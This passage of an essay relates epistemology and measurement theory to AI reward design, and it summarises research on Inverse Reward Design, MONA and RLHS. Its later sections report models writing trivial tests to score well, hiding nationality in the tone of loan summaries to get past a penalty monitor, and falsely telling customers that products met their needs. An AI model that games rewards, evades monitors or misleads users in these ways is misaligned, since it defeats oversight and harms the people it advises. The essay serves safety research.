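Externalists reject the sixth step. They hold that facts the believer is unaware of can justify a belief. The best-known version is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, as long as the believer has no good reason to doubt it. Some beliefs, such as those that come straight from the senses, can then be basic. David Armstrong, another externalist, modeled such knowledge on the thermometer, a comparison Sellars thought inadequate.

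A standard objection is Keith Lehrer's story of Truetemp, who has a chip in his head that gives him very accurate beliefs about the temperature. He doesn't know about the chip and has never checked the beliefs. When he thinks it is exactly 47 degrees, he is right, but most people hesitate to say he is justified. Goldman responds that people in such cases have reasons for doubt and are ignoring them. Jack Lyons instead says the problem is that the chip isn't a perceptual system, and argues that intuitions change if we imagine a species that has evolved an organ for sensing temperature.

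Rewards can have the same structure. Suppose a programmer decides on a whim to reward a faint tremor in the phone's motion sensor, and the tremor happens to track fitness in 95 per cent of users, though nobody has checked. A reliabilist can say the tremor was good evidence of fitness all along, while a follower of Sellars would say nobody had any reason to rely on it. Both can agree that the users will probably get fitter for a while. But a team choosing between the tremor and the pulse can't cite the tremor's reliability as a reason to choose it if nobody knows it is reliable. Training on the tremor may still succeed because it is reliable, but the team has no grounds to expect that beforehand.

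Training can also make a signal less reliable. Ordinary perception doesn't have this problem, since limes don't change colour when a child learns to report on them. Suppose that out of 100 users, 30 take up exercise and get fitter, 5 start a beta-blocker, and only these 35 see their pulse fall. A fall is then a correct sign of fitness in 30 cases out of 35, or 86 per cent. If the assistant learns to recommend the drug because users find it easier than exercise, the next 100 might include 20 who exercise and 60 who take the drug. A fall would now be correct in 20 cases out of 80, or 25 per cent, although the watch is just as accurate as before. A designer who knows why exercise lowers the pulse can anticipate this and ask about medication. Someone who inherited a reliable signal without knowing why it works may not notice until users complain.

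Externalists reasonably object that their opponents demand too much. In *BonJour's 'Basic Antifoundationalist Argument'*, Howard-Snyder argues that BonJour's reasoning commits him to a rule that a belief is justified only if the believer justifiably believes the premises of an argument for it. Those premises would need arguments of their own, and given the limits of human minds, nobody would be justified in believing anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on foundationalism adds that the problem would also defeat the coherence theory BonJour then favoured, because believers would first have to be justified in thinking that their beliefs cohered.

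BonJour's rule would be absurd if applied to rewards. The team would have to justify its trust in the oxygen test, then in the test's gas analyser, then in the supplier's calibration, and so on, and no reading would ever count as evidence. A more sensible standard would require justification only where someone has a specific doubt, and drug use is an obvious reason to doubt a heart rate reading. This standard is weaker than BonJour's, but it fits Sellars's view that people can question any claim, though not all claims at once.

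### Pain and other outcomes that people feel

Richard Fumerton defends the given in a different way, by appealing to direct acquaintance, the kind of awareness people have of their own pain. On his account, a person is justified in believing "my head hurts" when they are acquainted with the pain, with the thought that their head hurts, and with the correspondence between the two. Acquaintance isn't a belief, so it doesn't need justification. Fumerton argues that the combination can still justify a belief, because one of the things the person is acquainted with is a thought, which can be true or false. Hasan (2013) compares three attempts to escape the dilemma, including one from BonJour's later work, and concludes that only Fumerton's seems to succeed. Howard-Snyder offers another way out by denying that every experience with a content needs justification. This is plausible at least for pain,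 since people don't need a justification for having a headache.

If Fumerton is right, then Silver and Sutton's headache example is the best case for an outcome that is evidence without any prior theory. The person with the headache may know that it hurts without relying on anything else. But the training system receives only a report, such as "6 out of 10" typed into a phone. The designers aren't acquainted with anybody's pain but their own, so they need to know that such reports are reliable signs of pain. Most of the other outcomes that Silver and Sutton list, such as carbon dioxide levels and exam results, aren't things that anyone could be acquainted with in Fumerton's sense.

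Sellars argues that to recognise that something looks green, a person must already have the concept of being green, which includes knowing in what circumstances to look at a thing to find out its colour. In *A Myth resurgent*, Koons (2016) defends this priority of "is" over "looks" against recent critics and argues that it undermines classical foundationalism. If Sellars and Koons are right, rewarding the assistant when users feel fitter does not avoid the need for a prior idea of fitness, because users already rely on one when they report feeling fitter, and a user who thinks fitness means a slow pulse will give different reports from one who thinks it means climbing stairs without getting out of breath.

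Beliefs and wishes can also affect how things seem. The foundationalism entry discusses Jill, who fears that Jack is angry with her and so sees anger in his face. The example is an objection to philosophers such as Michael Huemer, who holds that if something seems true, one has some justification for believing it unless there are reasons for doubt. Likewise, a user who has just watched their pulse drop by 20 beats may feel fitter because of the number. Designers who treated the reading and the feeling as independent evidence would then count the reading twice, and they could discover this only by learning what caused the feeling.

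### Learning that needs no knowledge

An outcome can still change a learner, and Sellars's account of how people acquire concepts depends on such changes. He writes that even the concepts of colours come from "a long process of publicly reinforced responses to public objects". A child picks up these habits one at a time, well before anyone could say that the child knows what green is, because having one such concept requires having many others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can correctly be described as knowing things once they have enough of these habits, connected in the right way.

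BonJour makes a similar concession. He says that justification is irrelevant when someone learns the meaning of a word from examples that others point out. A model that receives 1s and 0s is in much the same position, since it doesn't need to know what the numbers indicate. Sellars's dilemma is therefore an objection to treating the training, without further knowledge, as training towards success, and not to the claim that outcomes can train a system.

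The adults who teach a child colour words can usually tell green from blue. If they praised the child at random, they would still affect the child's habits, but they wouldn't be teaching the word. So the child can start without a theory because the adults already have one, much as the health assistant relies on its designers. But the child eventually learns enough to judge colours too, and can point out that a shirt only looked green because of the lamp. A health assistant whose rewards depend only on the pulse can't learn from those rewards that the drug doesn't count.

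## The case that measurements can correct the theories behind them

A beta-blocker can slow the heart without making anyone fitter, which people learned by measuring both pulse and oxygen uptake. Each measurement relied on theory, but together they counted against the theory that a slower pulse means a fitter person. Many philosophers of science think this kind of correction is normal. They accept that every measurement rests on assumptions, agree with Sellars that science corrects itself, and ask what makes the correction possible.

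### Four ways for theory to enter an observation

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave an early account of theory-ladenness, the dependence of an observation (or of its use as evidence) on theoretical assumptions. In 1906 he imagined a visitor to a laboratory who finds a physicist watching a spot of light move as an iron bar swings. The physicist explains that he is measuring the electrical resistance of a coil. The visitor can see the light and the bar but not the resistance, because recognising it requires electrical theory. Duhem also argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone. If a prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions behind it is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

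In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson asked whether two astronomers see the same thing at dawn if one thinks the sun goes round the earth and the other thinks the earth goes round the sun. He answered that in an important sense they don't. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) applied the idea to whole communities of scientists.

These writers made several claims at once, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) treats them separately. One is that beliefs change what people perceive. In 1875 Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops from memory and made them symmetrical. When he photographed splashes in 1894, they were irregular. He then found, among his old drawings, irregular splashes that he had dismissed as accidents.

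Theory also affects what words mean. Joseph Priestley taught Antoine Lavoisier a test for gases that involved reading a water level in a tube. Priestley thought the level indicated phlogiston, a substance that burning supposedly released, and Lavoisier came to think it indicated oxygen, but they went on reporting the same levels.

A theory can also affect what people choose to record. Kuhn suggested that a follower of Aristotle watching a pendulum would note the weight of the stone and how long it took to stop, while Galileo noted the radius and the time per swing.

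Finally, some assumptions have to be true for a reading to count as evidence. A thermometer reading supports a diagnosis of fever only if thermometers of that type respond properly to body heat. This is so even if the nurse has never thought about how thermometers work.

Replacing human raters with sensors deals with the problem of perception, because expectations don't affect a watch's readings. Worthington's camera is a good argument for doing so. But sensors don't remove the other three kinds of theory-ladenness from the health assistant's reward.

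### Whether beliefs change what people see

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing inwards and the other has arrowheads pointing outwards. People who measure the lines learn that they are equal but still see them as unequal. The philosopher Jerry Fodor concluded that vision is largely unaffected by what a person believes. If so, scientists with rival theories can look at the same dial and see the same number.

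Paul Churchland replied that an insulated visual system isn't neutral, because it has built-in assumptions, which could be false even if everybody shares them. He also argued that long training changes perception, and cited people who gradually learned to cope with lenses that turned their view upside down.

Brewer and Lambert, in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, agree with Fodor about the illusion but reject his general view. They cite an experiment in which first-year college students watched an iron ball and a plastic ball fall. Students who expected the iron ball to fall faster were more likely to report that it did. In another experiment, people who had just looked at pictures of animals tended to see an ambiguous drawing as a rat instead of a man. Brewer and Lambert point out that such effects occur when the evidence is ambiguous, degraded or hard to judge. They doubt that a theory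 could make a scientist misread a needle pointing clearly at 10.

Training observers to expect an effect doesn't always make them see it. In *Theory Dependence and Observation*, Siegel and Silins describe how observers prepared for the 1874 transit of Venus by practising on models that showed the planet's image stretching as it crossed the sun's edge. Most didn't see the stretching during the actual transit.

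This is moderately encouraging for the use of sensors and less so for satisfaction reports. It is easy to read "67" on a watch, but answering "Do you feel fitter than a month ago?" takes the kind of difficult judgement that beliefs can sway.

Even when readings are clear, theory can still influence the rest of the work. In one of Brewer's experiments, people who had read that dinosaurs were warm-blooded found data that fitted that theory more believable than did people who had read the opposite, though both groups saw the same data. Physicists have noticed something similar in measurements of physical constants, which cluster around one value for years and then jump to another. Brewer and Lambert report the explanation that experimenters keep looking for errors until their result roughly agrees with the accepted one. A team that checks its sensors only when the assistant scores badly would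 have the same problem.

### When assumptions are harmless

Philosophers of science have largely stopped treating theory-ladenness as a defect. If the assumptions behind a reading are correct, they do no harm, and without them the reading would be a meaningless number. They are most clearly harmless when they are sound and nobody is using the reading to test them. For example, a doctor who takes a patient's temperature relies on the physics of thermometers but isn't testing it.

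The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and argues that even assuming the theory under test is often harmless, since it is a problem only if the assumption guarantees the result. The assumption that charge comes in equal units partly motivated Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment, which measured the charge of the electron, but the drops could still have yielded charges with no common unit.

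The pulse reward fails this test because it assumes that a falling pulse means a fitter user and counts every fall as a success, so no record from the watch could count against the assumption. Millikan's experiment depended on theory just as much, but its results could have shown that he was wrong.

His work also shows how such a test can be weakened. In April 1912 he wrote "Publish" beside his data for one oil drop. He then calculated its charge, found that it disagreed with his other results, and wrote "Won't work". He never published the drop or explained why he left it out. Designers who discard unusual nights of heart-rate data likewise need a reason beyond how the data look.

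James Bogen and James Woodward's distinction between data and phenomena helps explain what a reward should respond to. Data are individual records, shaped partly by the circumstances of measurement. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves, his figures reflected where the electrodes were placed, the nerve's slow decay, and his teacher's heavy footsteps on the stairs. Phenomena are the stable facts that scientists infer from data, such as that lead melts at about 327.5°C. Theories usually predict phenomena rather than individual thermometer readings.

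Tonight's pulse reading of 67 is a datum from which designers might infer a phenomenon, such as an improvement in the user's fitness. That inference takes both statistics and causal knowledge, such as which readings a loose strap has spoiled. A training algorithm receives only the score, so the designers have to make the inference beforehand. Averaging more nights would reduce the error from a loose strap but not from a beta-blocker, which lowers the pulse every night.

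### Chadwick's visit to Pettersson's laboratory

In the 1920s Hans Pettersson in Vienna and Ernest Rutherford in Cambridge disagreed about which elements give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Their assistants counted the particles by watching a screen for faint flashes. Pettersson's assistants reported flashes from silicon and several other elements, but Rutherford's did not.

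Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory to investigate. His own expectations could have biased what he saw, so he asked Pettersson's assistants to watch the screen while he secretly switched the apparatus between its normal state and one in which no particles could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in each state, and the two sides agreed to reject the data.

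Chadwick needed only a little theory for this. He had to assume that particles can't cause flashes on a screen they don't reach, which Pettersson had no reason to deny. He didn't need to know whether silicon disintegrates. Robert Wood had ended another controversy in much the same way. French physicists had published hundreds of papers on a supposed radiation called N-rays, until Wood disturbed the apparatus and found that the observers still detected them.

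The bisoprolol trial happens to provide a similar check on the pulse reward, because the drug changed the men's pulses independently of training. A designer could also check satisfaction reports by giving some users harmless but useless advice. If those users reported feeling the same improvement in fitness as everyone else, the reports would be poor evidence that the real advice improves fitness.

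### Thermometers without a theory of temperature

Chadwick could rely on an apparatus that both sides understood, but the makers of early thermometers had no agreed theory of heat and no better instrument to check against. Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) is a history of how scientists learned to measure temperature without either.

Temperature measurement started with bodily sensation. Some fluids expand as they become warmer to the touch, so a tube of fluid, which Chang calls a thermoscope, can show which of two things is hotter without giving a number. People trusted the thermoscope because it mostly agreed with their sensations, and then used it to correct those sensations. Someone who moves one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm bowl feels two different temperatures, while the thermoscope shows one. Chang's rule is that a new standard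 should agree sufficiently with the old one but may overrule it in particular cases.

Measuring temperature in numbers required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, lists early candidates including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and "blood heat". Boiling water seemed better until Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove dissolved air and found that the water could reach 112.2°C before boiling. Scientists got steadier results from the steam above boiling water, though this steadiness turned out to depend on dust that happened to be in the air.

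Thermometers calibrated to the same fixed points still gave different readings between those points. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. Choosing among them seems to require knowing which fluid expands evenly with temperature, and finding that out seems to require a thermometer that already works.

Henri Victor Regnault avoided this problem in the nineteenth century by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. *How scientists made temperature measurable*, by Granados Mateo, reports that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled at different densities agreed to within about 0.3°C. The mercury thermometers therefore couldn't all be right, though this didn't prove that the air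 thermometers were.

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration: people adopt an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. One of his examples, from Daniel Fahrenheit's work on mixing fluids, is simple enough to put into numbers. Suppose two fluids would reach 40°C when mixed, but the vessel contributes a tenth of the final temperature. The experimenter doesn't know the answer, so they start with the vessel at a guess of 50°C. The mixture comes to

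$$0.9 \times 40 + 0.1 \times 50 = 41$$

They then repeat the experiment with the vessel at 41°C and get 40.1°C, and again at 40.1°C and get 40.01°C, using each inaccurate result to get a more accurate one.

But the procedure corrects only the error from the vessel. If the thermometer always reads two degrees too high, the results converge just as well on 42 instead of 40. Because the results can agree with each other and still be wrong, the experimenter needs another kind of thermometer.

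Chang holds that scientists can't judge progress in measurement by its closeness to the truth, because nobody can compare a thermometer reading with the temperature itself. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, replies that when methods with different assumptions converge on a precise number, the number reflects something in the world. Scientists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance, from the random jiggling of tiny grains and also from the charge of the electron. The first method relied on the jiggling and the second treated it as a source of error, yet the results agreed. Isaac adds that convergence doesn't support assumptions that all the methods share. These methods all assumed that matter consists of particles, so their agreement wasn't independent evidence for particles.

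Thermometry began with some theory. Isaac notes that even the thermoscope required someone to suppose that whatever made the fluid expand also made the hand feel warm. This theory was small and vague, but the instruments built on it helped to produce a much better one.

### The dispute over theory-free machine learning

Some writers have suggested that machine learning lets scientists do without theory and allow large datasets to "speak for themselves". Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the theory-free ideal and argues that no scientific use of machine learning meets it, because generalising from examples always requires assumptions about which features matter and what counts as the same event recurring. Andrews also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm generalises better than any other when all possible environments are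 weighted equally, so an algorithm can do well in our world only if it is suited to it.

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is Andrews's example of theory used well. The program takes in a protein's amino acid sequence and the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that change together as proteins evolve probably touch when the protein folds. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) extends the criticism to explanations of how AI systems work.

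Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, reply that Andrews and others have not separated building a model from using it. They use "theory" to mean the knowledge of a particular science, such as immunology. A traditional model of an epidemic needs such knowledge from the start. For example, its makers may leave out any route from "infected" back to "susceptible" because they believe that recovery brings immunity. A neural network's training procedure doesn't need such knowledge, and the same error formula can be used for cancer risk and personal finance. They call such steps "theory-indifferent", but agree that scientists need theory to interpret and apply the finished model.

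The disagreement is smaller than it looks. The no-free-lunch theorems show that learning needs some assumptions, but these needn't come from biology. They could be very general, such as the assumption that similar cases have similar answers. AlphaFold shows that biological assumptions can help enormously, but not that every model needs them.

The distinction in Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) fits rewards rather well. GRPO's formula is theory-indifferent, since it treats scores from a heart monitor exactly like scores from a mathematics checker, but the scoring rule is not, because someone chose pulse as a sign of fitness. Termine, Ratti and Facchini also described "theory-infection", in which theory enters a model by a route unrelated to its construction. A language model that has absorbed medical beliefs from its training text would presumably be an example.

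### Rewards that results can revise

If the training formula works the same way whatever theory lies behind a reward, applying it won't show that the theory is wrong. The history of thermometers suggests two things that would let the designers detect the error.

The designers need several measurements that rest on different assumptions. A second watch would catch a faulty sensor, but it would misjudge beta-blocker users in the same way as the first. Timing how fast the user climbs stairs would be more useful, because the drug has no obvious way to improve that time. If pulse falls and stair times don't improve, at least one assumption is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which one, so Duhem's problem remains, but the designers know which assumptions to check.

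Correction also requires some way for the results to change the measure. Silver and Sutton's two-level proposal provides this through the user's satisfaction reports, but a dashboard that only displays stair times next to an unchangeable pulse reward does not.

Designers could also weaken an assumption and see how much the result changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among five general strategies from Doboszewski and Elder (2025) for reducing the risks of relying on theory-laden results. In the earlier example of 100 users, leaving out people on beta-blockers would have removed 5 of the 35 apparent successes at first, but 60 of the 80 after the assistant had learned to recommend the drug. A change that large would have shown that the reward now depended mostly on a doubtful assumption.

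*Inverse Reward Design*, by Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), builds part of this caution into the AI system. Designers usually write a reward with certain situations in mind, and the system then meets others. The paper therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designers want, instead of as a definition of it. Let $\tilde r$ be the written reward, $\tilde M$ the environment that the designers had in mind, and $r^*$ the reward they really intend. The system assumes that

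$$P(\tilde r \mid r^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta \, \mathbb{E}[\,r^*(\xi) \mid \tilde r, \tilde M\,]\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the behaviour that the written reward produces in that environment, and $\beta$ stands for how carefully the designers choose. In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour they actually want. The system then uses Bayes's rule to work backwards from the written reward to the probable intentions.

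Suppose the health assistant's designers are choosing between rewarding a lower pulse and rewarding higher oxygen uptake, and they test both on a version that can recommend only walks, podcasts and mattresses. Both rewards lead it to recommend walks. The designers' choice of the pulse reward is therefore no evidence of whether they want fitness or a slow heart, and a system that began by treating the two goals as equally likely should continue to do so. Beta-blockers lower the pulse without improving fitness, so when they later become an option, the system has a reason to hold off recommending them or to ask the designers.

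Now suppose beta-blockers were an option during the tests, so that rewarding pulse produces drug use and rewarding oxygen uptake produces walking. To designers who want fitness, walking is worth 1 and the drug 0. To designers who want a slow heart, the drug is worth 1 and walking, which has a quarter of the effect, is worth 0.25. If $\beta$ is 2, the first group would choose the pulse reward about 12 per cent of the time and the second about 82 per cent. A system that starts with even odds and sees the designers choose the pulse reward should now be 87 per cent confident that they want a slow heart. With the drug available, the same written reward is much better evidence of what the designers want.

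In the 2017 experiments, a robot crossed small simulated worlds to reach a target. The designers wrote the reward for an environment without lava, so it didn't specify how to treat lava. A robot that took the reward literally would cross lava to save time, while one that reasoned about the designers' intentions and planned for the worse possibilities went around it. The same caution would presumably make the robot avoid harmless or useful things that its designers hadn't thought of.

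Later work gives the system more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), by Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, designers write a separate reward for each environment and the system infers a common intention from all of them, much as Pouillet combined several imperfect instruments to find the freezing point of mercury. *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, by He and Dragan (2021), searches for environments where the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer before deployment. The 2025 work also starts from a written reward, and learns from people's preferences how to correct its faults.

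These methods improve the inference from what designers wrote to what they want. In the 2017 version, however, even a surprising outcome after deployment can't revise that inference. The methods also need a theory of how designers choose rewards. If the health assistant's designers picked pulse only because the watch measured it, a $\beta$ of 2 greatly overstates how carefully they chose the reward.

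### Correcting a judgement of worth

Outcomes can prompt people to change their minds about what is worth having. A user who asks to lose weight might lose ten kilos, feel weak and miserable, and decide that weight wasn't what mattered. The outcome would have this effect only because the user also judged that being miserable is bad. This reliance on another judgement doesn't by itself make worth different from temperature. Scientists also corrected thermometers with other fallible thermometers, and Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough. The philosopher John Rawls similarly described moral reasoning as adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together.

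The comparison gets weaker on the question of what counts as an improvement. Chang measures progress by qualities such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity. The NYU notes define epistemic iteration as a process that serves "certain epistemic goals", and scientists bring those goals to it. A health assistant could likewise develop a precise and consistent account of what its user wants without showing that the user wants the right things.

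Isaac's argument from convergence is also weaker when applied to judgements about what is worth having. If a mercury thermometer reads 50 and a water thermometer reads 26 in the same bath, at least one is wrong, but an angina patient who welcomes a 20-beat drop in pulse and a runner who has no use for it can both be right. Moral realists, who believe there are facts about what is worth having, might expect judgements to converge more on larger questions. Even then, agreement would be good evidence only if people had reached it from different starting points, because a shared upbringing could produce it just as easily.

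After months of congratulating a user on their low pulse, the assistant could also lead them to value a low pulse for its own sake. The user's satisfaction reports would then agree with the watch's readings, whether the user had learned something about what matters to them or had only adopted the assistant's standard.

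## The case for judging actions before their outcomes

An assistant that can change what its user values can also raise the satisfaction reports that are supposed to correct it. Some safety researchers conclude that an evaluator should judge an assistant's actions before seeing their results, using the evaluator's own understanding of what is sensible. Silver and Sutton want to remove this prejudgement because it caps performance. Its defenders accept some loss of performance for the sake of safety.

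Suppose the health assistant first suggests that the watch should record the user's pulse only during sleep, because those readings are steadier. It then gives some harmless advice, and a month later the average recorded pulse has dropped. Hearts beat more slowly during sleep, so the average would have dropped without the advice. Neither step looks suspicious, but rewarding the drop reinforces both, and training makes the combination more common even if nobody has noticed how it works.

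An evaluator who scores the first step when the assistant takes it can judge only whether recording during sleep is a good idea. They may well approve, but the step gets no extra reward for the false improvement that follows. Unlike a reward tied to results, which reinforces any way of reaching them, approval rewards only steps that make sense to the evaluator.

### From scored steps to MONA

Process supervision became prominent through work on mathematics. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding the steps of a model's solutions to word problems with rewarding only the final answers. The two methods produced similar numbers of correct answers, but feedback on the steps led to fewer correct answers that rested on bad reasoning. In the same year Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for supervising processes on safety grounds. They wanted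 systems built from steps that people could understand, so that nobody had to trust a system just because it had been optimised for good results. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues found that a reward model trained on people's labels for individual steps was better at picking out correct solutions than one trained on final answers.

Mathematics is well suited to judging actions before their outcomes because a step in a proof is valid or invalid whatever comes after it. But a suggestion about when to record someone's pulse is good or bad mainly because of its consequences, so an evaluator who scores it in advance has to predict them.

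Scoring every step also leaves a loophole. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early step for later steps' rewards, so a system can still learn to use one step to make the next step's score easier to get. *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to close this loophole. It trains each step only on that step's own reward, which an overseer sets by considering the step's expected later effects.

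### Credit that stops after one step

If $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a$ that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Big]$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected total of all later rewards, with $\gamma$ (a number between 0 and 1) giving less weight to those further off. MONA removes the second term and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

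$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The system can still learn to take actions that help much later, but only if the overseer can see why they would help.

One of the DeepMind experiments shows the difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, received a programming task in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. It then wrote code that could get full marks by passing those tests. A language model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not how much of the task they covered.

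Suppose a model's tests score 0.9 whether they are thorough or trivial, and its code then scores 0.6 against thorough tests and 1.0 against trivial ones. Ordinary training adds the two scores, giving 1.5 for thorough tests and 1.9 for trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA judges the first step by its own score, which is 0.9 either way, so it gives the model no incentive to write easier tests.

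The real results followed this pattern in ten training runs with each method. Ordinary training earned more reward than MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests, even though both methods used exactly the same scores. The set-up was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at these problems, so the researchers had to prompt it to act as a bad programmer to give training something to improve. They acknowledge that this probably affected what it learned.

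### The loan experiment

A second experiment bears more directly on whether outcomes can determine what counts as success. Gemini had to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after seeing only the rewritten version. Another model penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text, even an implicit one.

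The researchers invented the applications and deliberately biased them. Whether an applicant's cash flow was positive or negative matched the correct decision 70 per cent of the time, but nationality matched it every time. A system that obeyed the instruction therefore couldn't get a perfect score.

Ordinary training nevertheless produced a score well above what was possible without using nationality, while the average penalty stayed below 0.002 out of 1. The model had learned to convey nationality covertly through the tone of its summary, so the second step only had to respond to that tone. One application came from a teacher who earned $61,468 a year, spent $61,113 and wanted to borrow $5,000. The summary mentioned a very low debt-to-income ratio when the teacher was Welsh, but included a warning that she had very little disposable income when the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English".

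MONA reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, then stopped improving. Changing the nationality on the applications made no real difference to its results, but it made the ordinarily trained model's results much worse.

The outcome measurement here was sound. Nationality predicted the correct decision in this invented world, so a more accurate record of the loans would have rewarded discrimination just as strongly. The designers objected to how the model reached its decisions, and they could not have derived that objection from any number of loan results. The penalty was an attempt to treat discrimination as another outcome, by measuring it and including it in the reward, but the model found a way around it.

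### What the overseer is allowed to know

Farquhar and colleagues say that approval must not depend on observing what the action led to. They tested an exception in which they passed each loan summary to a frozen copy of the decision-maker (one that training no longer changed) and used the resulting score as the approval, instead of asking for an opinion of the summary. The main model soon learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries again, and the frozen copy responded to that tone.

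The paper therefore arranges possible overseers along a scale that runs roughly from safe and limited to capable and hard to understand. The most cautious overseer asks whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the task personally. A less cautious one assumes that the system will continue the task and estimates how useful the step will be. A still less cautious one simulates what happens next, and the least cautious waits for the real result, which turns MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

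An overseer who only forecasts can still forecast the wrong thing. The paper considers using a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen, to judge loan summaries. A sharp trader might notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly bet that the summary would earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve of the trick because the forecast was accurate. The overseer has to forecast whether the step is good by the designers' standards, not what score it will earn.

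Judging actions before their outcomes requires all of evaluator theory, as well as a belief about which actions lead to success. Silver and Sutton's proposal lets an evaluator do without that belief. The belief can rest on earlier outcomes. For example, a doctor who refuses to approve the beta-blocker plan knows what the drug does from earlier trials that measured outcomes. The doctor judges this advice before seeing its outcome, and the judgement is protected because the assistant had no influence over the trials.

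### The price of approval

In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that looked like a mistake to expert observers but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues admit that MONA would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn. They also point out that Go has a perfectly specified reward. When the reward may be faulty, people can't always tell whether a baffling strategy is a discovery or an exploit.

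MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that looked up the expected answer to each test. Someone therefore has to divide the work into steps small enough to judge but large enough to be useful. This may be hard with a very capable system, which can do a lot of damage in one step.

The method also doesn't guarantee that a system won't scheme over several steps. It only removes the training incentive to do so, and the paper proves a version of this claim using causal diagrams. At each step, a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not its later rewards. The incentive to influence approval matters when an agent explains its plan before the overseer scores it. The explanation may lead to a better-informed judgement, but it also gives the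 agent a chance to talk the overseer into a bad one.

In January 2025 the researchers proposed MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow. They didn't recommend it for the models of the time, because people could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That division seems reasonable, but the evidence comes from two-step tasks and a small grid world, while the argument is about much more capable systems.

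### Asking shoppers after they have bought

The best evidence against judging in advance concerns the weakness that MONA leaves open, an adviser's ability to influence the person who scores it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that someone who rates advice on the spot is rating a forecast of how well it will turn out. An adviser that makes this forecast more optimistic can get a better rating without giving better advice.

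The researchers trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two fairly small language models, to advise simulated customers. In the main setting, a shop, each customer had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the adviser could see a table of the products' features. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and also judged which conversation in a pair had given better service. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

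In one version, the simulated customer gave feedback right after deciding what to buy. In the other, which the researchers call hindsight simulation, the customer first learned something about the result, such as whether the television met the requirement.

The researchers scored the advice with a measure they called true utility:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product fails the requirement} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{if the product meets it} \end{cases}$$

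If the cheapest 8K television costs $900, a customer who buys another 8K set for $1,200 scores 0.75, while one who buys a 4K set scores −1.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. With hindsight, both rose. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The model trained on immediate feedback told the customer that two did, while the model trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The pattern also appeared in models trained to recommend restaurants and university courses.

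They then recruited 200 people online and assigned half to each version of Llama-3-8B. Each participant received a requirement, questioned the adviser, made a decision and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product was suitable. Participants then rated the service again, and buyers could keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
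| Rating before seeing the result (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after seeing the result (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two advisers almost equally before they knew the result. But by the researchers' measure, the adviser trained on immediate feedback left people worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. The researchers found no significant correlation between people's first ratings of that adviser and how well they had done.

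This is strong evidence that untrained people are poor judges of advice they can't check. It also suggests that training on their immediate opinions can make the problem worse, since the model learns which errors they miss.

### What made hindsight work

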